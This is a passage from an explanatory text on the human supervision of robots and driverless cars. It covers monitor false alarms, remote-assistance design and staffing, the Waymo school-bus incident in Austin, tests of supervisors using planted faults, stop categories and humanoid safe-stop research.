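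Setting the limit so that 5 per cent of successful runs exceed it at each separate moment would cause too many false alarms. If a run had 20 independent moments, 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent, of successful runs would set off at least one alarm. Combining monitors also raises the false-alarm rate. Liu and colleagues set a 15 per cent false-alarm rate for each of ReAP's two parts, a detector and a predictor. On OpenVLA, the detector raised false alarms in 14 of 75 successful runs and the predictor in 13, but at least one of them did so in 21, or 28 per cent.

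The ranking argument requires new runs to be *exchangeable* with the calibration runs, meaning that shuffling them together would make no statistical difference. New lamps in a warehouse can break this condition. If the lamps raise every score, many more than 5 per cent of successful runs will exceed the old threshold. If they lower every score, the false alarms stop, but so do some of the real ones. A new task or a software update can also break the condition, and Park and colleagues accept that it holds only approximately on unfamiliar tasks.

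Engineers can recalibrate a monitor with successful runs from new conditions, which restores the false-alarm rate but gives the monitor no information about what failure looks like in those conditions. After Liu and colleagues recalibrated ReAP for three new tasks, its balanced accuracy on them was 68 per cent, compared with 77 per cent on familiar tasks.

### Fifty-nine alarms, nine failures

Suppose a robot does 1,000 runs and fails in 10. Its monitor catches 90 per cent of failures and raises a false alarm in 5 per cent of successful runs. It therefore gives 9 real alarms and 0.05 × 990, or about 50, false ones. Of about 59 alarms, only 15 per cent are real, and one failure passes unnoticed. In general,

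share of alarms that are real = (f × c) ÷ (f × c + (1 − f) × a)

where f is the share of runs that fail, c the share of failures caught and a the false-alarm rate.

Half the runs fail in Bhardwaj and colleagues' test. The same monitor would look excellent in such a test, because 95 per cent of its alarms would be real. As a robot improves, f shrinks and a larger share of the monitor's alarms is false. If a robot failed once in 100 runs and ReAP kept the rates in the table, about one alarm in five would be real with π0 and one in 35 with OpenVLA.

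The person who receives the 59 alarms soon learns that most are false. If she taps "continue" every time without looking, she will be right in 50 cases and miss all nine failures. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.9 per cent.

The monitor can still be useful. If each check takes a minute and each undetected failure takes two hours to clean up, an hour of checking saves 18 hours of cleaning. But this holds only if she examines the fifty-ninth alarm as carefully as the first.

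Engineers can send fewer alarms to the person overseeing a robot by requiring two signals to agree. When Liu and colleagues required alarms from both parts of ReAP, false alarms on OpenVLA fell from 21 to 6, but the failures caught also fell from 62 to 41. Where pausing is safe, a better approach is for the robot to stop, look again and retry the movement, and to call the person only if that fails. A false alarm then delays the robot by a few seconds without interrupting the person.

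### Designing the request

Suppose a car has stopped behind a school bus and its software can't tell whether the red lights are off. The remote assistant was doing something else a moment ago, so the car's request for help has to include enough evidence for her to judge for herself. She needs several seconds of uncropped video, with the time it was recorded, because the lights flash and a cropped picture can hide the stop arm. If a robot asks for help at a glass door, she also needs the lidar map beside the camera picture, since either may miss the glass.

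The request for help should include the reason for the alarm, because "no progress for 30 seconds" and "successive plans disagree" require different checks. If a reasoning trace is shown at all, it should be lower on the screen, because it may not reflect what caused the behaviour.

"Bus not loading. Proceed?" suggests an answer, and an assistant who has just dismissed fifty false alarms will be inclined to give it. A neutral version asks about something she can see:

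> Are the bus's red lights flashing, or is its stop arm out? Yes / No / Can't tell. If you answer No, the car will check again and then pass the bus.

Without the option "Can't tell", an unsure person has to guess. She learns from the last sentence what her answer will permit. The software should show its own estimate only after she has replied. If she sees it first, she may adopt it, and her agreement then adds little evidence.

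Allen Ren and colleagues proposed a method for choices with more than two answers in *Robots That Ask For Help* (2023). A language model suggests several next steps, conformal prediction removes the unlikely ones, and the robot asks a person only if more than one remains. For example, if the robot is told to put "the bowl" in the microwave and there is a metal bowl and a plastic one, it asks which to use. The method guarantees that the right option will usually be on the list, but not that the person will choose it. This guarantee also depends on conditions staying the same. Ajith and colleagues name this approach as a possible next step for RoboMonitor.

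While it waits for a person to reply, the machine should stay in a state that is safe for as long as the reply might take. An arm holding a hot pan should put it down if it can, because switching off might drop the pan. A delivery robot should ask at the kerb, before it starts to cross. Silence must never count as permission, so if nobody answers, the robot should stay where it is or move to a safer place, and call someone else.

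A reply also goes out of date. If the assistant takes ten seconds to answer, her reply describes the bus as it was ten seconds earlier. Her "No" should therefore permit only one manoeuvre, and only for a short time, and the car should check the lights again just before it moves.

A car's sensors may contradict the remote assistant helping it. The car should obey an instruction to stop at once, whatever its sensors report, because stopping unnecessarily usually only causes a delay. Wrongly permitting it to move is more dangerous, as Waymo found in Austin when a remote assistant wrongly answered a car's question about a school bus. If an assistant answers "No" when asked whether a school bus has its red lights on, but the software still detects them, the car should stay put and send the frames that show them to a second person. The drawback is that software that mistakes a red advertisement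 on the back of the bus for lights could hold up the car and the traffic behind it until that person replies.

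## Choosing, staffing and testing human supervisors

Neutral questions and second opinions make wrong answers less likely, but a supervisor still has to read the screen correctly, possibly at five in the morning after hundreds of routine requests. Companies decide who supervises, how many machines each person is responsible for and whether anyone checks their work. Experiments on attention give companies some idea of how well supervisors are likely to perform.

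### How well people watch and take over

Bainbridge's half-hour limit on watching a quiet display goes back to wartime research on radar operators. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer that moved around a blank dial in equal steps. Twelve times each half-hour it jumped two steps at once, and they had to press a key whenever they saw this. They missed about 16 per cent of the jumps in the first half-hour and about 26 per cent in the second, and did no better for the rest of the two-hour session.

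People are also more likely to miss things that are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked volunteers to find tools in cluttered pictures, much as an airport screener looks for weapons. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30 per cent when only one picture in a hundred did. A remote assistant who checks hundreds of harmless scenes for each dangerous one is looking for similarly rare targets.

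Reliable automation makes supervisors more likely to miss failures. In a 1993 experiment by Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh, volunteers steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel while an automatic system monitored the engines. They caught 82 per cent of the system's failures when its reliability varied, but 33 per cent when it stayed constant. Volunteers who only had to monitor the automation did not have this problem, so giving supervisors other work to keep them alert can make them miss more failures.

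Supervisors can also fail to act on a hazard they are looking at. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) had 76 drivers supervise a car that seemed to drive itself very well on a test track. After half an hour the car headed for an obstacle, and 21 drivers crashed into it while looking straight at it, apparently because they expected the car to avoid it. A camera that checks gaze would have flagged the safety driver in Tempe, who was looking at her phone, but not these 21 drivers.

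Drivers who do respond vary widely in how quickly they take over. A 2019 review by Bo Zhang and colleagues collected 129 studies of people taking over from automated cars. The average takeover time was about 2.7 seconds, but averages for different experimental conditions ranged from 0.7 to nearly 20 seconds. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton asked 26 drivers in a simulator to take over when there was no emergency. Half took over within 4.6 seconds when they had been watching the road and within 6.1 seconds when they had been reading. The slowest took almost 26 seconds. These figures measure when drivers took the controls, which may be before they understood what was happening. They also come from people sitting in the car, whereas a remote assistant starts with no view of the scene.

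### Four jobs

People who answer questions and people who steer may both be called "remote operators." Which of these findings apply to a particular operator depends on what she can see and change.

| Role | Sees | Can change | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety driver | The road itself, and feels the car move | Steering and brakes, immediately | Stops expecting to be needed |
| Remote assistant | Images from the car and its question | An answer, an approval or a suggested path | Knows nothing of what happened before the request |
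| Remote driver | Delayed video | Steering and speed | Reacts to where the car was a moment ago |
| Supervisor of many machines | A list of machines and alarms | Which machines run and who helps them | Can't follow any one of them closely |

Delay matters most to the remote driver. If video takes 300 milliseconds to reach her, a car at 40 km/h has travelled 3.3 metres by the time she sees the picture, and her command then has to travel back. At 16 km/h the distance is 1.3 metres. The same delay affects a remote assistant less, because she usually takes seconds to read the scene and the car is often standing still. But she can't react in time to protect a child who runs into the road. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, warn against treating an available takeover button as proof of effective control, which is even less likely when the supervisor isn't watching.

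### The wrong answer in Austin

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped in the right-hand westbound lane of East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up students. Its red lights were flashing and both stop arms were out. The street has two through lanes each way and no divider, so Texas law required traffic in both directions to stop. A Waymo car with nobody in it, coming the other way in clear daylight on a dry road, was the first vehicle to stop, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

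Three cars then passed the bus in the westbound lane beside it. The Waymo, still stopped, sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car went by in the lane to the Waymo's right. The assistant, in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo drove past the bus with the stop arms still out, and the car behind it followed. In all, six vehicles passed the bus illegally, and there was no crash. A month earlier, Waymo had recalled its software to correct how its cars behaved around school buses.

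The NTSB calls its account preliminary and has not determined the cause. Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months (*NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*). The board has not said what the assistant saw on her screen, how long she looked or whether she knew what her answer would permit. The question also combined two facts, so "No" could have meant that the vehicle wasn't a school bus or that its signals were off.

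Still, it is clear that the car was behaving correctly when it asked for help and made its mistake after a person replied. This counts against treating a human as an extra layer of safety. Asking for help reduces risk only if people make fewer mistakes than the software in the cases where it asks.

Waymo and its competitors say their cars can reject unsafe advice. That protection works best when a suggested path would cause a collision, because the car can check the path against its sensor data. It is much weaker when the car requests advice on something its software is uncertain about. For example, a collision check may not catch bad advice to drive past a stopped bus on an empty stretch of road.

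It would help more if the car stayed put whenever its software still detected the signals. Suppose the software misreads 10 per cent of the active signals it refers to assistants, and the assistants misread 2 per cent. A car that always followed the assistant's answer would illegally pass 2 per cent of those buses. If it passed only when the software and the assistant both judged the signals to be off, it would pass 0.2 per cent, provided their mistakes were unrelated. The real figure would be higher, because a van that hides the stop arm from the cameras also hides it from the assistant.

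### What the companies disclosed

In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies about their remote staff. Aurora (2026), May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox replied by letter. Some gave his office further figures, which appear in *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026).

| Company | Where remote staff work | One-way delay | What they can do |
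|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan and two Philippine cities | Median 150 ms in the US, 250 ms abroad | Answer questions, suggest paths |
| Tesla | Austin and Palo Alto | Not given | Advise, change the path, drive slowly as a last resort |
| Zoox | Several US centres | At worst 333 ms | Assess the scene, suggest paths |
| May Mobility | Ann Arbor | 100–140 ms, at worst 500 | Suggest or approve driving choices |
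| Motional | Las Vegas | 300 ms to the person, 80 ms back | Approve a plan or suggest another |
| Nuro | United States | 200 ms | Give limited, structured input |
| Aurora (trucks) | Pittsburgh and Coppell, Texas | Not given | Give information and advice |

Only Waymo said how many people it has on duty, about 70 at any time for some 3,000 cars. Half of these workers are in the Philippines. Tesla was the only company to say that its staff may drive a car remotely, and it limits this to rare cases in which everything else has failed. The car must be stationary when the remote driver takes control, and its speed can't exceed 10 miles per hour (16 km/h). Waymo has a tool for prompting a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 miles per hour, but says it has never used it outside training.

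Aurora's assistants work 12-hour shifts, day or night, while May Mobility's work less than eight hours and take a 10-minute break after every 75 minutes of work. Waymo tests applicants for colour blindness and spatial recognition, and its Philippine staff need good English and a local driving licence. It evaluates its agents on correctness and handling time. These measures can conflict if managers reward speed, because an agent who is unsure whether a stop arm is hidden behind a van should take longer.

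Markey's office made five main criticisms. Every company refused to disclose how often its staff help. Only Waymo employs people overseas, and only Waymo has a large share of staff without American driving licences. Delays vary, and there is no common limit on them. The Austin incident casts doubt on the claim that cars ignore bad advice.

Waymo replied that its Philippine agents train on local road rules and don't handle the most complex cases, and that distance matters less than network quality. It said the frequency of requests was a trade secret and that the raw number would be misleading, because its cars resolve the vast majority of requests themselves before anyone answers. May Mobility said companies' figures aren't comparable. Several companies said delay is less of a concern because the car keeps driving itself and can stop safely if no answer comes.

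The criticism about delay is the weakest of the five. The 300-millisecond figure that the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites as dangerous comes from research on remote driving, and the report acknowledges that nobody has established a limit for remote assistance. The report also raises a slow connection or the lack of an American licence as possible explanations for the Austin error. Both are less likely because the assistant was in Michigan, and at least five people driving on that street also passed the bus. The refusal to give request rates is more serious, because without them no outsider can judge whether 70 people are enough.

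Senator Edward J. Markey has asked federal regulators to investigate, and his office announced that he would also introduce a bill with standards for delay, qualifications, location and reporting (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). In July the regulator opened a public docket on new guidance for driverless vehicles that covers remote assistance (Mondaq, *Green Lights And Red Flags*, 2026).

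### How many people a fleet needs

The number of assistants busy at any moment is, on average,

vehicles × requests per vehicle per hour × seconds per request ÷ 3,600

Suppose 1,000 vehicles each make two requests an hour, and each request takes a person 30 seconds. Handling the requests occupies 1,000 × 2 × 30 ÷ 3,600, or about 17 people. At twenty requests an hour per vehicle, it occupies about 167.

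Seventeen people would not be enough for the first case, because requests arrive unevenly. With random arrivals and the usual spread of handling times, a standard queueing formula gives an average wait of about 80 seconds for a team of 17. Adding three people cuts the wait to 3 seconds. To fill those 20 seats around the clock, the company has to employ at least 84 people on 40-hour weeks, before allowing for holidays and sickness.

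A company with comfortable staffing on every ordinary day can still fail completely on a day when demand surges. Suppose demand rises tenfold while those 20 people are on duty. They can answer 40 requests a minute, but the cars initially send 333. If each car stands still until it gets an answer, about 850 of the 1,000 cars will be waiting after ten minutes, and those joining the queue will wait more than 20 minutes.

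Something similar happened in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a power cut switched off traffic lights across a large part of the city. According to School Bus Fleet's *Senate Report*, hundreds of Waymo cars stalled in intersections and blocked emergency vehicles. Waymo explained a few days later that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from a person. It said the cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the surge of requests had created a backlog. Waymo has not published the number of requests, so only the general pattern can be compared with the worked example.

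The requests came together because they had the same cause. Staffing for average demand assumes that cars run into trouble independently of one another, which isn't true in a power cut, a flood or a faulty software update. Keeping 167 people on hand for such a day would be wasteful. Waymo said it would give its cars information about power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively, which removes requests but also removes a human check. Zoox monitors how busy its staff are and offers fewer robotaxis when they are overloaded, but this doesn't help cars already stuck in an intersection.

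Waymo's published figures put a rough upper limit on how much help its cars get. *Advice not control* (2026) reports over 400,000 rides a week. Seventy people on duty around the clock supply 11,760 hours a week, or less than 1.8 minutes per ride, even without breaks. If each request took 30 seconds and all 3,000 cars were running, the staff could answer at most 2.8 requests per car per hour. That is too little for people to be secretly driving the cars, but enough for an assistant to be involved in most rides.

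### When the supervisor is only there for show

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 policies that require people to oversee algorithms used by governments. He argues first that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies require. They defer to bad recommendations, override good ones and often can't tell the two apart. His second, more damaging argument is that the policies make flawed systems look acceptable, because a person is supposed to catch the errors. Officials then adopt tools they would otherwise have had to reject, and when something goes wrong, the front-line worker takes the blame instead of those who chose the system.

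Green puts the burden of proof on the agency that wants to rely on human supervisors. Before the public reviews the decision, he wants the agency to justify using the algorithm at all and to show by experiment that the proposed oversight works. He does not conclude that governments should simply remove the supervisors.

Makers of driverless cars can reply that they don't rely on human assistants for safety. Aurora, for example, requires its trucks to remain safe even if no assistant ever responds. But a company that takes this position can't also count its assistants as a safeguard, and Waymo's letter describes the extra context they provide as "a helpful safety redundancy". By Green's test, Waymo would need to show that its agents' answers are right more often than the car's own best guess. An outside firm, TÜV SÜD, audited Waymo's remote assistance in 2025, but Waymo's description of the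 audit covers only training, daily practice and conformity with an industry guideline, and gives no error rate.

At a 2025 seminar at Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre, researchers from law, psychology and computing developed a more hopeful account of what makes oversight effective. *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues) reports the seminar's view that an overseer needs enough power over the system, enough knowledge of the situation and suitable intentions. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a framework, in which monitoring works only if the overseer receives the relevant information, notices it and interprets it correctly. To intervene successfully, she must also be able to act, and the action must be feasible in the time available.

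These conditions suggest five possible causes for the Austin investigators to check. The video may not have shown the stop arms. The assistant may have overlooked them, or she may have noticed them and misunderstood the question. She may have lacked an option for "can't tell", or felt pressed to answer quickly. The framework also separates real-time oversight from two other layers. In the systemic layer, developers look for patterns across many cases and change the system, while the compliance layer enforces the rules. An assistant can't fix a badly worded prompt during a request, but developers can fix it in the systemic layer.

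Gaube and colleagues agree with Green that poorly designed oversight creates an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so. They differ mainly in how much they expect better design to help. Work on the framework can't settle this yet, because Gaube and colleagues tried it as a documentation template in hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis, and did not measure whether it prevented errors.

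### Testing supervisors with planted faults

The evidence Green asks for is not hard to collect. Airports already test baggage screeners with software that inserts images of fictional weapons into X-ray pictures of real bags and records whether the screener reacts. A robotaxi company could put recorded scenes with known answers into an assistant's queue of live requests. One scene might show a stopped school bus with its lights flashing while other cars drive past. The assistant shouldn't be able to tell the test from a live request, and her answer must not reach any vehicle. The software should withdraw the test if a real car is waiting.

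The companies do some of this. Waymo trains its agents on recordings of real events, Tesla's team leaders audit random requests, and Zoox says it regularly tests its staff. None of the seven letters describes planting faults in live work. An audit of random requests can miss dangerous mistakes, because dangerous cases are rare in any sample and the auditor may make the same mistake as the assistant. The tester knows the right answer to a planted case beforehand.

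A test should follow each fault to its end. In an invented example, a company plants 200 faults in simulated operations:

| Measure | Cases | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Detection: the supervisor noticed the fault | 180 of 200 | 90% |
| Correct intervention: she took the right action in time | 150 of 180 | 83% |
| Recovery: the machine ended up in a safe state | 144 of 150 | 96% |

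The supervisor and the machine together dealt safely with only 72 per cent of the faults, although each share looks respectable on its own. The stage at which cases fail suggests the remedy. If supervisors miss faults, the company needs better video, shorter shifts or more training. If they notice a fault but act too late, the company probably needs more staff or a simpler screen. If recovery fails, the problem is usually in the machine.

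Testers also need to count interventions in sound cases, since a supervisor who stops every car catches every fault. Psychologists separate her ability from her caution with a measure of sensitivity:

d′ = z(share of faults caught) − z(share of sound cases stopped)

where z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve. A supervisor who catches 90 per cent of faults and stops 20 per cent of sound cases scores 2.1. Another who catches 80 per cent and stops 5 per cent scores 2.5. The second is better at telling them apart, though she misses twice as many faults, and the company could ask her to be more cautious. The first needs clearer information or more training, because more caution would only make her stop more sound cases.

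If planted faults are frequent, supervisors will expect them and perform better than they would on an ordinary shift, as the volunteers did when half the pictures contained a tool. If they are rare, the test takes a long time. An assistant who answers 500 requests a shift, with one planted fault in every hundred, needs 60 shifts to see 300 planted faults. Catching all 300 would show that her miss rate is below about 1 per cent. A company can get a result much sooner by pooling a whole team's answers, but a good average may hide one person who is nearly always wrong. The company also has a reason to keep planting faults after the test, since expecting them helps people stay alert.

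Other roles need different tests. To test a safety driver, examiners should introduce a steering fault on a closed track with an instructor at a second brake, preferably after an uneventful hour. They should not do this on a public road with only the safety driver in the car. A fleet supervisor should face a replay of the San Francisco power cut, with hundreds of requests arriving together, to measure how soon she takes cars off the road.

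The company should also run the same planted faults without a supervisor. If the software stops for 95 per cent of the buses on its own but only 93 per cent with a supervisor, the supervisor is making the car less safe.

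## Stopping the system and taking control

A supervisor who notices a fault in time still needs a command that will help and that the machine can carry out. The options range from advice the machine can disregard to cutting its power.

### Six kinds of override

Suppose the delivery robot has stopped in front of roadworks on the pavement. The table lists how a person can intervene, from mildest to most forceful.

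| Override | At the roadworks | What still has to work |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | "The gap on the left is wide enough" | All of the robot's software, which checks the advice against its sensors |
| Changed goal | "Deliver to the back entrance instead" | All of the robot's software |
| Veto | "Don't take that path" | All of the robot's software, which has to find another path or wait |
| Direct control | A person steers the robot | Cameras, radio link, motors and brakes |
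| Controlled stop | The robot brakes to a standstill under power | The brakes and the program that applies them |
| Removal of power | A switch disconnects the motors | The switch |

More forceful overrides rely on less of the machine's software, so the right choice depends on what has failed. If a robot can't detect glass, it could still hit a glass door after being given a new destination. Cutting the power works even if every program on the robot has crashed, but the robot can then do nothing to protect itself or anyone else. On a slope, it may roll away unless its brakes engage without power.

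### Stop categories

Schneider Electric's *What are the 3 stop categories according to EN60204-1?* summarises the three ways to stop a machine defined in the machinery standard EN 60204-1. A *category 0* stop cuts power to the motors immediately. A *category 1* stop keeps the power on until the machine has come to rest and then cuts it. A *category 2* stop brings the machine to rest under control and leaves the power on.

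An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1, according to iTeh's *Safety of machinery*, which summarises a 2006 edition of the emergency-stop standard. The stop stays in force until somebody resets it where it was triggered. The reset permits a restart but must not itself start the machine, because whoever pressed the button may still be inside.

These rules work well for a lathe or a conveyor, which is usually harmless once it has stopped and lost power.

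### Why no single stop is always safe

A car that stops in a live motorway lane may cause a crash. A drone falls if it loses power and can hover only until its battery runs out, so it has to land, preferably away from people. A walking robot may fall onto the person who pressed its stop button.

Engineers therefore give each machine several *minimal risk conditions*, the stable, stopped states it should reach when it can't continue safely. A car might first try to reach a parking space, then the edge of the road, and only then stop in its lane with its hazard lights on. If its cameras have failed, it may only be able to stop in its lane. The order also has to change with the situation. For example, the Cruise car that dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco should not have pulled over.

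UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous driving in June 2026. The rules call the state a car should fall back to a "mitigated risk condition". In *ADS* (2026), a comment on the draft, the engineering society SAE pointed out that manufacturers would not have to report a car that reached this condition in an unsafe place, and that the draft did not define an unsafe place. Under that wording, a manufacturer could treat a stop on a level crossing as a successful fallback.

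### Stopping a robot that has to balance

A two-legged robot stays upright only because its software keeps adjusting its joints, so it falls over when it loses power. Safety standards treat a machine without power as safe, and *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) calls this mismatch the "fail-passive gap".

The Siemens team put a Unitree G1 humanoid to work in a cell measuring 3 by 1.5 metres, with a light curtain guarding the open side. If anything interrupts the curtain's beams or someone presses the emergency stop, a safety-rated controller sends a command by radio, and the robot's balancing software brings it to a standing halt. The robot stays there until a person confirms a reset.

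A conventional Siemens design that the team used for comparison cuts the power with two switches, which together fail dangerously about 1.5 times in a billion hours. Nobody has an equivalent figure for the robot's balancing software. The software also can't always stop the robot at once. If a stop command arrives while one foot is in the air, the robot generally has to finish the step, and braking too hard can make it fall.

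Ding and colleagues estimate that the stop takes at most about 1.1 seconds, of which the robot's own movement accounts for up to 1 second. But that total uses the ordinary radio delay of no more than 39 milliseconds. The system can wait up to 192 milliseconds before it treats the link as lost, which raises the maximum to about 1.27 seconds. A standard formula then gives the distance between the curtain and the hazard:

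minimum distance = approach speed × stopping time + allowance for reaching through the beams

At the standard walking speed of 1.6 metres per second, the first term alone is 2 metres, which is longer than the cell's shorter side. The distance needed is greater if the robot is walking towards the opening.

The team also broke the communication link in four ways, three times each. The robot came to a balanced standstill within 1.3 seconds every time. With only twelve trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as 22 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. None of the four faults disabled the robot's own computer, which receives the stop command and keeps the robot balanced.

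Whether a robot can be stopped safely depends on what it is doing when the stop is triggered. Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, trained a monitor to predict whether a stop would succeed. They took moments from a G1 robot's working runs, triggered a stop at each one in simulation, and recorded whether the robot reached a stable stance. In simulation, dangerous stops typically involved the robot's upper body hitting something while its feet stayed still. On five new runs of the real robot, the monitor correctly identified 94 per cent of the moments when a stop would fail and 70 per cent of those when it would succeed.

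A more cautious setting caught 99.4 per cent of the dangerous moments in simulation but also flagged 38 per cent of the safe ones. Sun and colleagues argue that accuracy above 99 per cent meets the requirements of SIL 2, an industrial reliability grade for safety functions. Their conclusion does not follow, because the grade applies to the whole safety function, including its hardware, and the monitor's accuracy depends on the floor. When the simulated floor had more grip than in training, the share of dangerous moments the monitor caught at the ordinary setting fell from 89 to 75 per cent. Three of the monitor's developers accept in the later Siemens paper, which they co-wrote, that such a monitor does not by itself provide the evidence needed for certification.

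*Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (Long, Abbeel and colleagues, 2026) adds a choice between stopping upright and falling in a controlled way. One network estimates the chance that a standing stop will succeed, and another estimates how close the robot is to an unrecoverable state. If the chance is too low or the robot is too close to that state, its joints switch to only resisting movement, and it sinks to the ground. In simulation, the standing stop succeeded in 96.4 per cent of 179,650 attempts from a wide range of human movements, but it became unreliable at speeds of around 2 to 3 metres per second.

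Of the stops that the two networks approved, 99.78 per cent succeeded. Of the stops that would have failed, the networks approved 3.89 per cent. If both figures refer to the same attempts, the networks also rejected about a third of the stops that would have succeeded. In those cases the robot would have gone down unnecessarily, which is acceptable in an empty cell but not beside a person.

### Standards for walking robots

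Existing standards do not cover industrial walking robots. BSI, the British standards body, explains that the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes robots that balance actively, the standard for industrial robots does not cover the risks of moving around, and the standard for service robots does not apply in industry.

ISO, the international standards organisation, is drafting ISO 25785-1 to fill this gap. It covers industrial robots, legged or wheeled, that need active control to stay balanced and that work in places with restricted public access. It excludes homes and other non-industrial settings, as well as robots whose speed and direction are controlled solely by an operator. A second part will cover how companies integrate the robots into their sites. The first part was a committee draft in June 2026, and ZDNet Korea's *"휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* reports that ISO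 aims to publish it around May 2028. More than 120 experts from 17 countries are working on it.

China has a draft plan for at least 100 humanoid-robot standards by 2028, some of them on safety, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026). In December the industry ministry proposed nine mandatory standards, each with 18 months for drafting. 72news.ru's *Китай решил запретить роботам вызывать у людей эмоциональную зависимость* (2026) reports that one would require a way to switch off a robot's emotional mode with a single press. The article does not mention a rule for stopping the robot's physical movement.

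Until such standards exist, a factory can certify the sensors and controllers around a walking robot, but it depends largely on the manufacturer's tests for the stop itself.

### Two seconds at 48 km/h

A car is travelling at 13.4 metres per second (48 km/h) when someone steps into the road. Its stopping distance is

speed × delay + speed² ÷ (2 × braking)

Suppose the car can brake at 6 metres per second squared. It takes 2 seconds in total for the video to reach a remote driver, for her to react and for her command to travel back. The car's own emergency braking takes 0.3 seconds to start.

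| Who brakes | Distance before braking | Distance while braking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote driver, 48 km/h | 26.8 m | 15.0 m | 41.8 m |
| Automatic braking, 48 km/h | 4.0 m | 15.0 m | 19.0 m |
| Remote driver, 16 km/h | 8.9 m | 1.6 m | 10.5 m |

The remotely driven car is still going at full speed at the point where automatic braking would have stopped it. If the pedestrian is 30 metres away, the car hits them at about 43 km/h. A faster connection helps only a little, because most of the 2-second delay is the driver's reaction time. Cutting 300 milliseconds from the delay shortens the 42-metre stopping distance by 4 metres.

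A remote driver therefore can't protect against sudden hazards at ordinary road speeds. The car's automatic braking has to stay on while she drives, and she should use direct control only to move the car slowly out of a difficult spot. Tesla's limit of 16 km/h is consistent with this. The UN rules do not settle the matter yet, since the drafting group has left remote assistance for later, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations.

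### When commands conflict

The remote driver may press the accelerator just as the car's software brakes for a cyclist, so engineers have to decide in advance which command takes priority. The default for a remote assistant's answers also works here: a command to stop overrides a command to go, whoever or whatever sends it. Only one person should be able to steer at a time, but several should be able to stop the car.

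Stopping by default is dangerous if the software brakes for a shadow and leaves the car on a railway line. Someone must then be able to override that particular stop, perhaps only at walking pace and after checking the other cameras. If remote drivers could turn off automatic braking whenever they found it annoying, they would eventually do so when there was a real cyclist ahead.

Transferring control should take three steps: a request, an acceptance and a confirmation. Until the confirmation arrives, whoever had control keeps it. If a remote driver's screen turns on before her steering wheel works, the software may release control while she believes it is still driving. Her controls should also match the car's current speed and steering angle before the transfer, or the car will lurch. When she hands control back, the software should first confirm that it has located the car and that conditions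 are within its operational design domain.

People inside the car also need to know who is driving. Under draft guidance to the UN rules, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises, the car should continuously show users the information they need to take over, for example through ambient lighting or a change of dashboard colour. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the motoring federation FIA warns against underestimating the demands on people who must supervise these systems. Users can see from the dashboard colour who is driving, but this doesn't prepare them to take over. The UN group's list for later also includes common rules for signals to people outside the car.

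If the radio link fails, the right response depends on who had control. A car that was only waiting for advice can stay put or continue by itself, but a car under remote driving has to brake or return control to its software. The car normally receives a short message at regular intervals, and it responds to a link failure when one is overdue. With the 192-millisecond limit from the Siemens cell, a car at 48 km/h would travel 2.6 metres before it detected the failure. A shorter limit would make it stop more often for harmless gaps in reception. The remote driver's screen also has to mark frozen video clearly, because an empty road looks much the same live or ten seconds old.

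### Police and other responders

A driverless car has no driver for a firefighter to signal to. Under British proposals for the UN guidance, also summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, the car must have strategies for detecting and responding to instructions from "road safety agents". These include instructions to pull over, give way, move aside or avoid a particular road, and they may come through lights, sirens, speech or written signs. The manufacturer can also meet the requirement through remote intervention or by letting the road safety agent drive.

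A self-driving car has to respond to real officers without letting everyone in a high-visibility jacket control it. The checks should depend on how much harm a mistake could do. The car can usually slow down or stop for anyone who seems to be directing traffic, because a prank would only delay it by a few minutes. A remote assistant should verify who is asking before the car unlocks its doors or lets someone drive it. Responders also need a way to keep the car still while they work beside it. No remote command should be able to cancel this hold, and it should work without a phone signal because networks often fail in the same emergencies.

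### Stopping a whole fleet

Cars running the same software release share its faults, so a company needs a way to command the whole fleet at once. But stopping every car immediately could leave hundreds of them in junctions and tunnels.

If 1,000 cars stop at once and 20 assistants each need 30 seconds to check a car before it may move, clearing them all takes 25 minutes. If 50 of the cars need a visit and ten crews spend half an hour on each, the last car blocks its street for two and a half hours. Waymo's cars obstructed emergency vehicles after the power cut in San Francisco, even though nobody had ordered them to stop.

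A company should therefore prepare several fleet commands, such as refusing new trips, keeping cars out of one district, parking after the current trip, or sending each car to the nearest safe stopping place. An immediate stop makes sense only if driving for a few more minutes is more dangerous than standing in the road, for example if an update has disabled pedestrian detection. A fault that affects only how the cars respond to school buses calls for a narrower command, such as keeping the fleet off the roads when the buses run.

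Two authorised people should approve an immediate stop of the whole fleet, because one mistaken command could block a city's roads. Getting a second approval takes time, so one person should be able to order milder measures alone.

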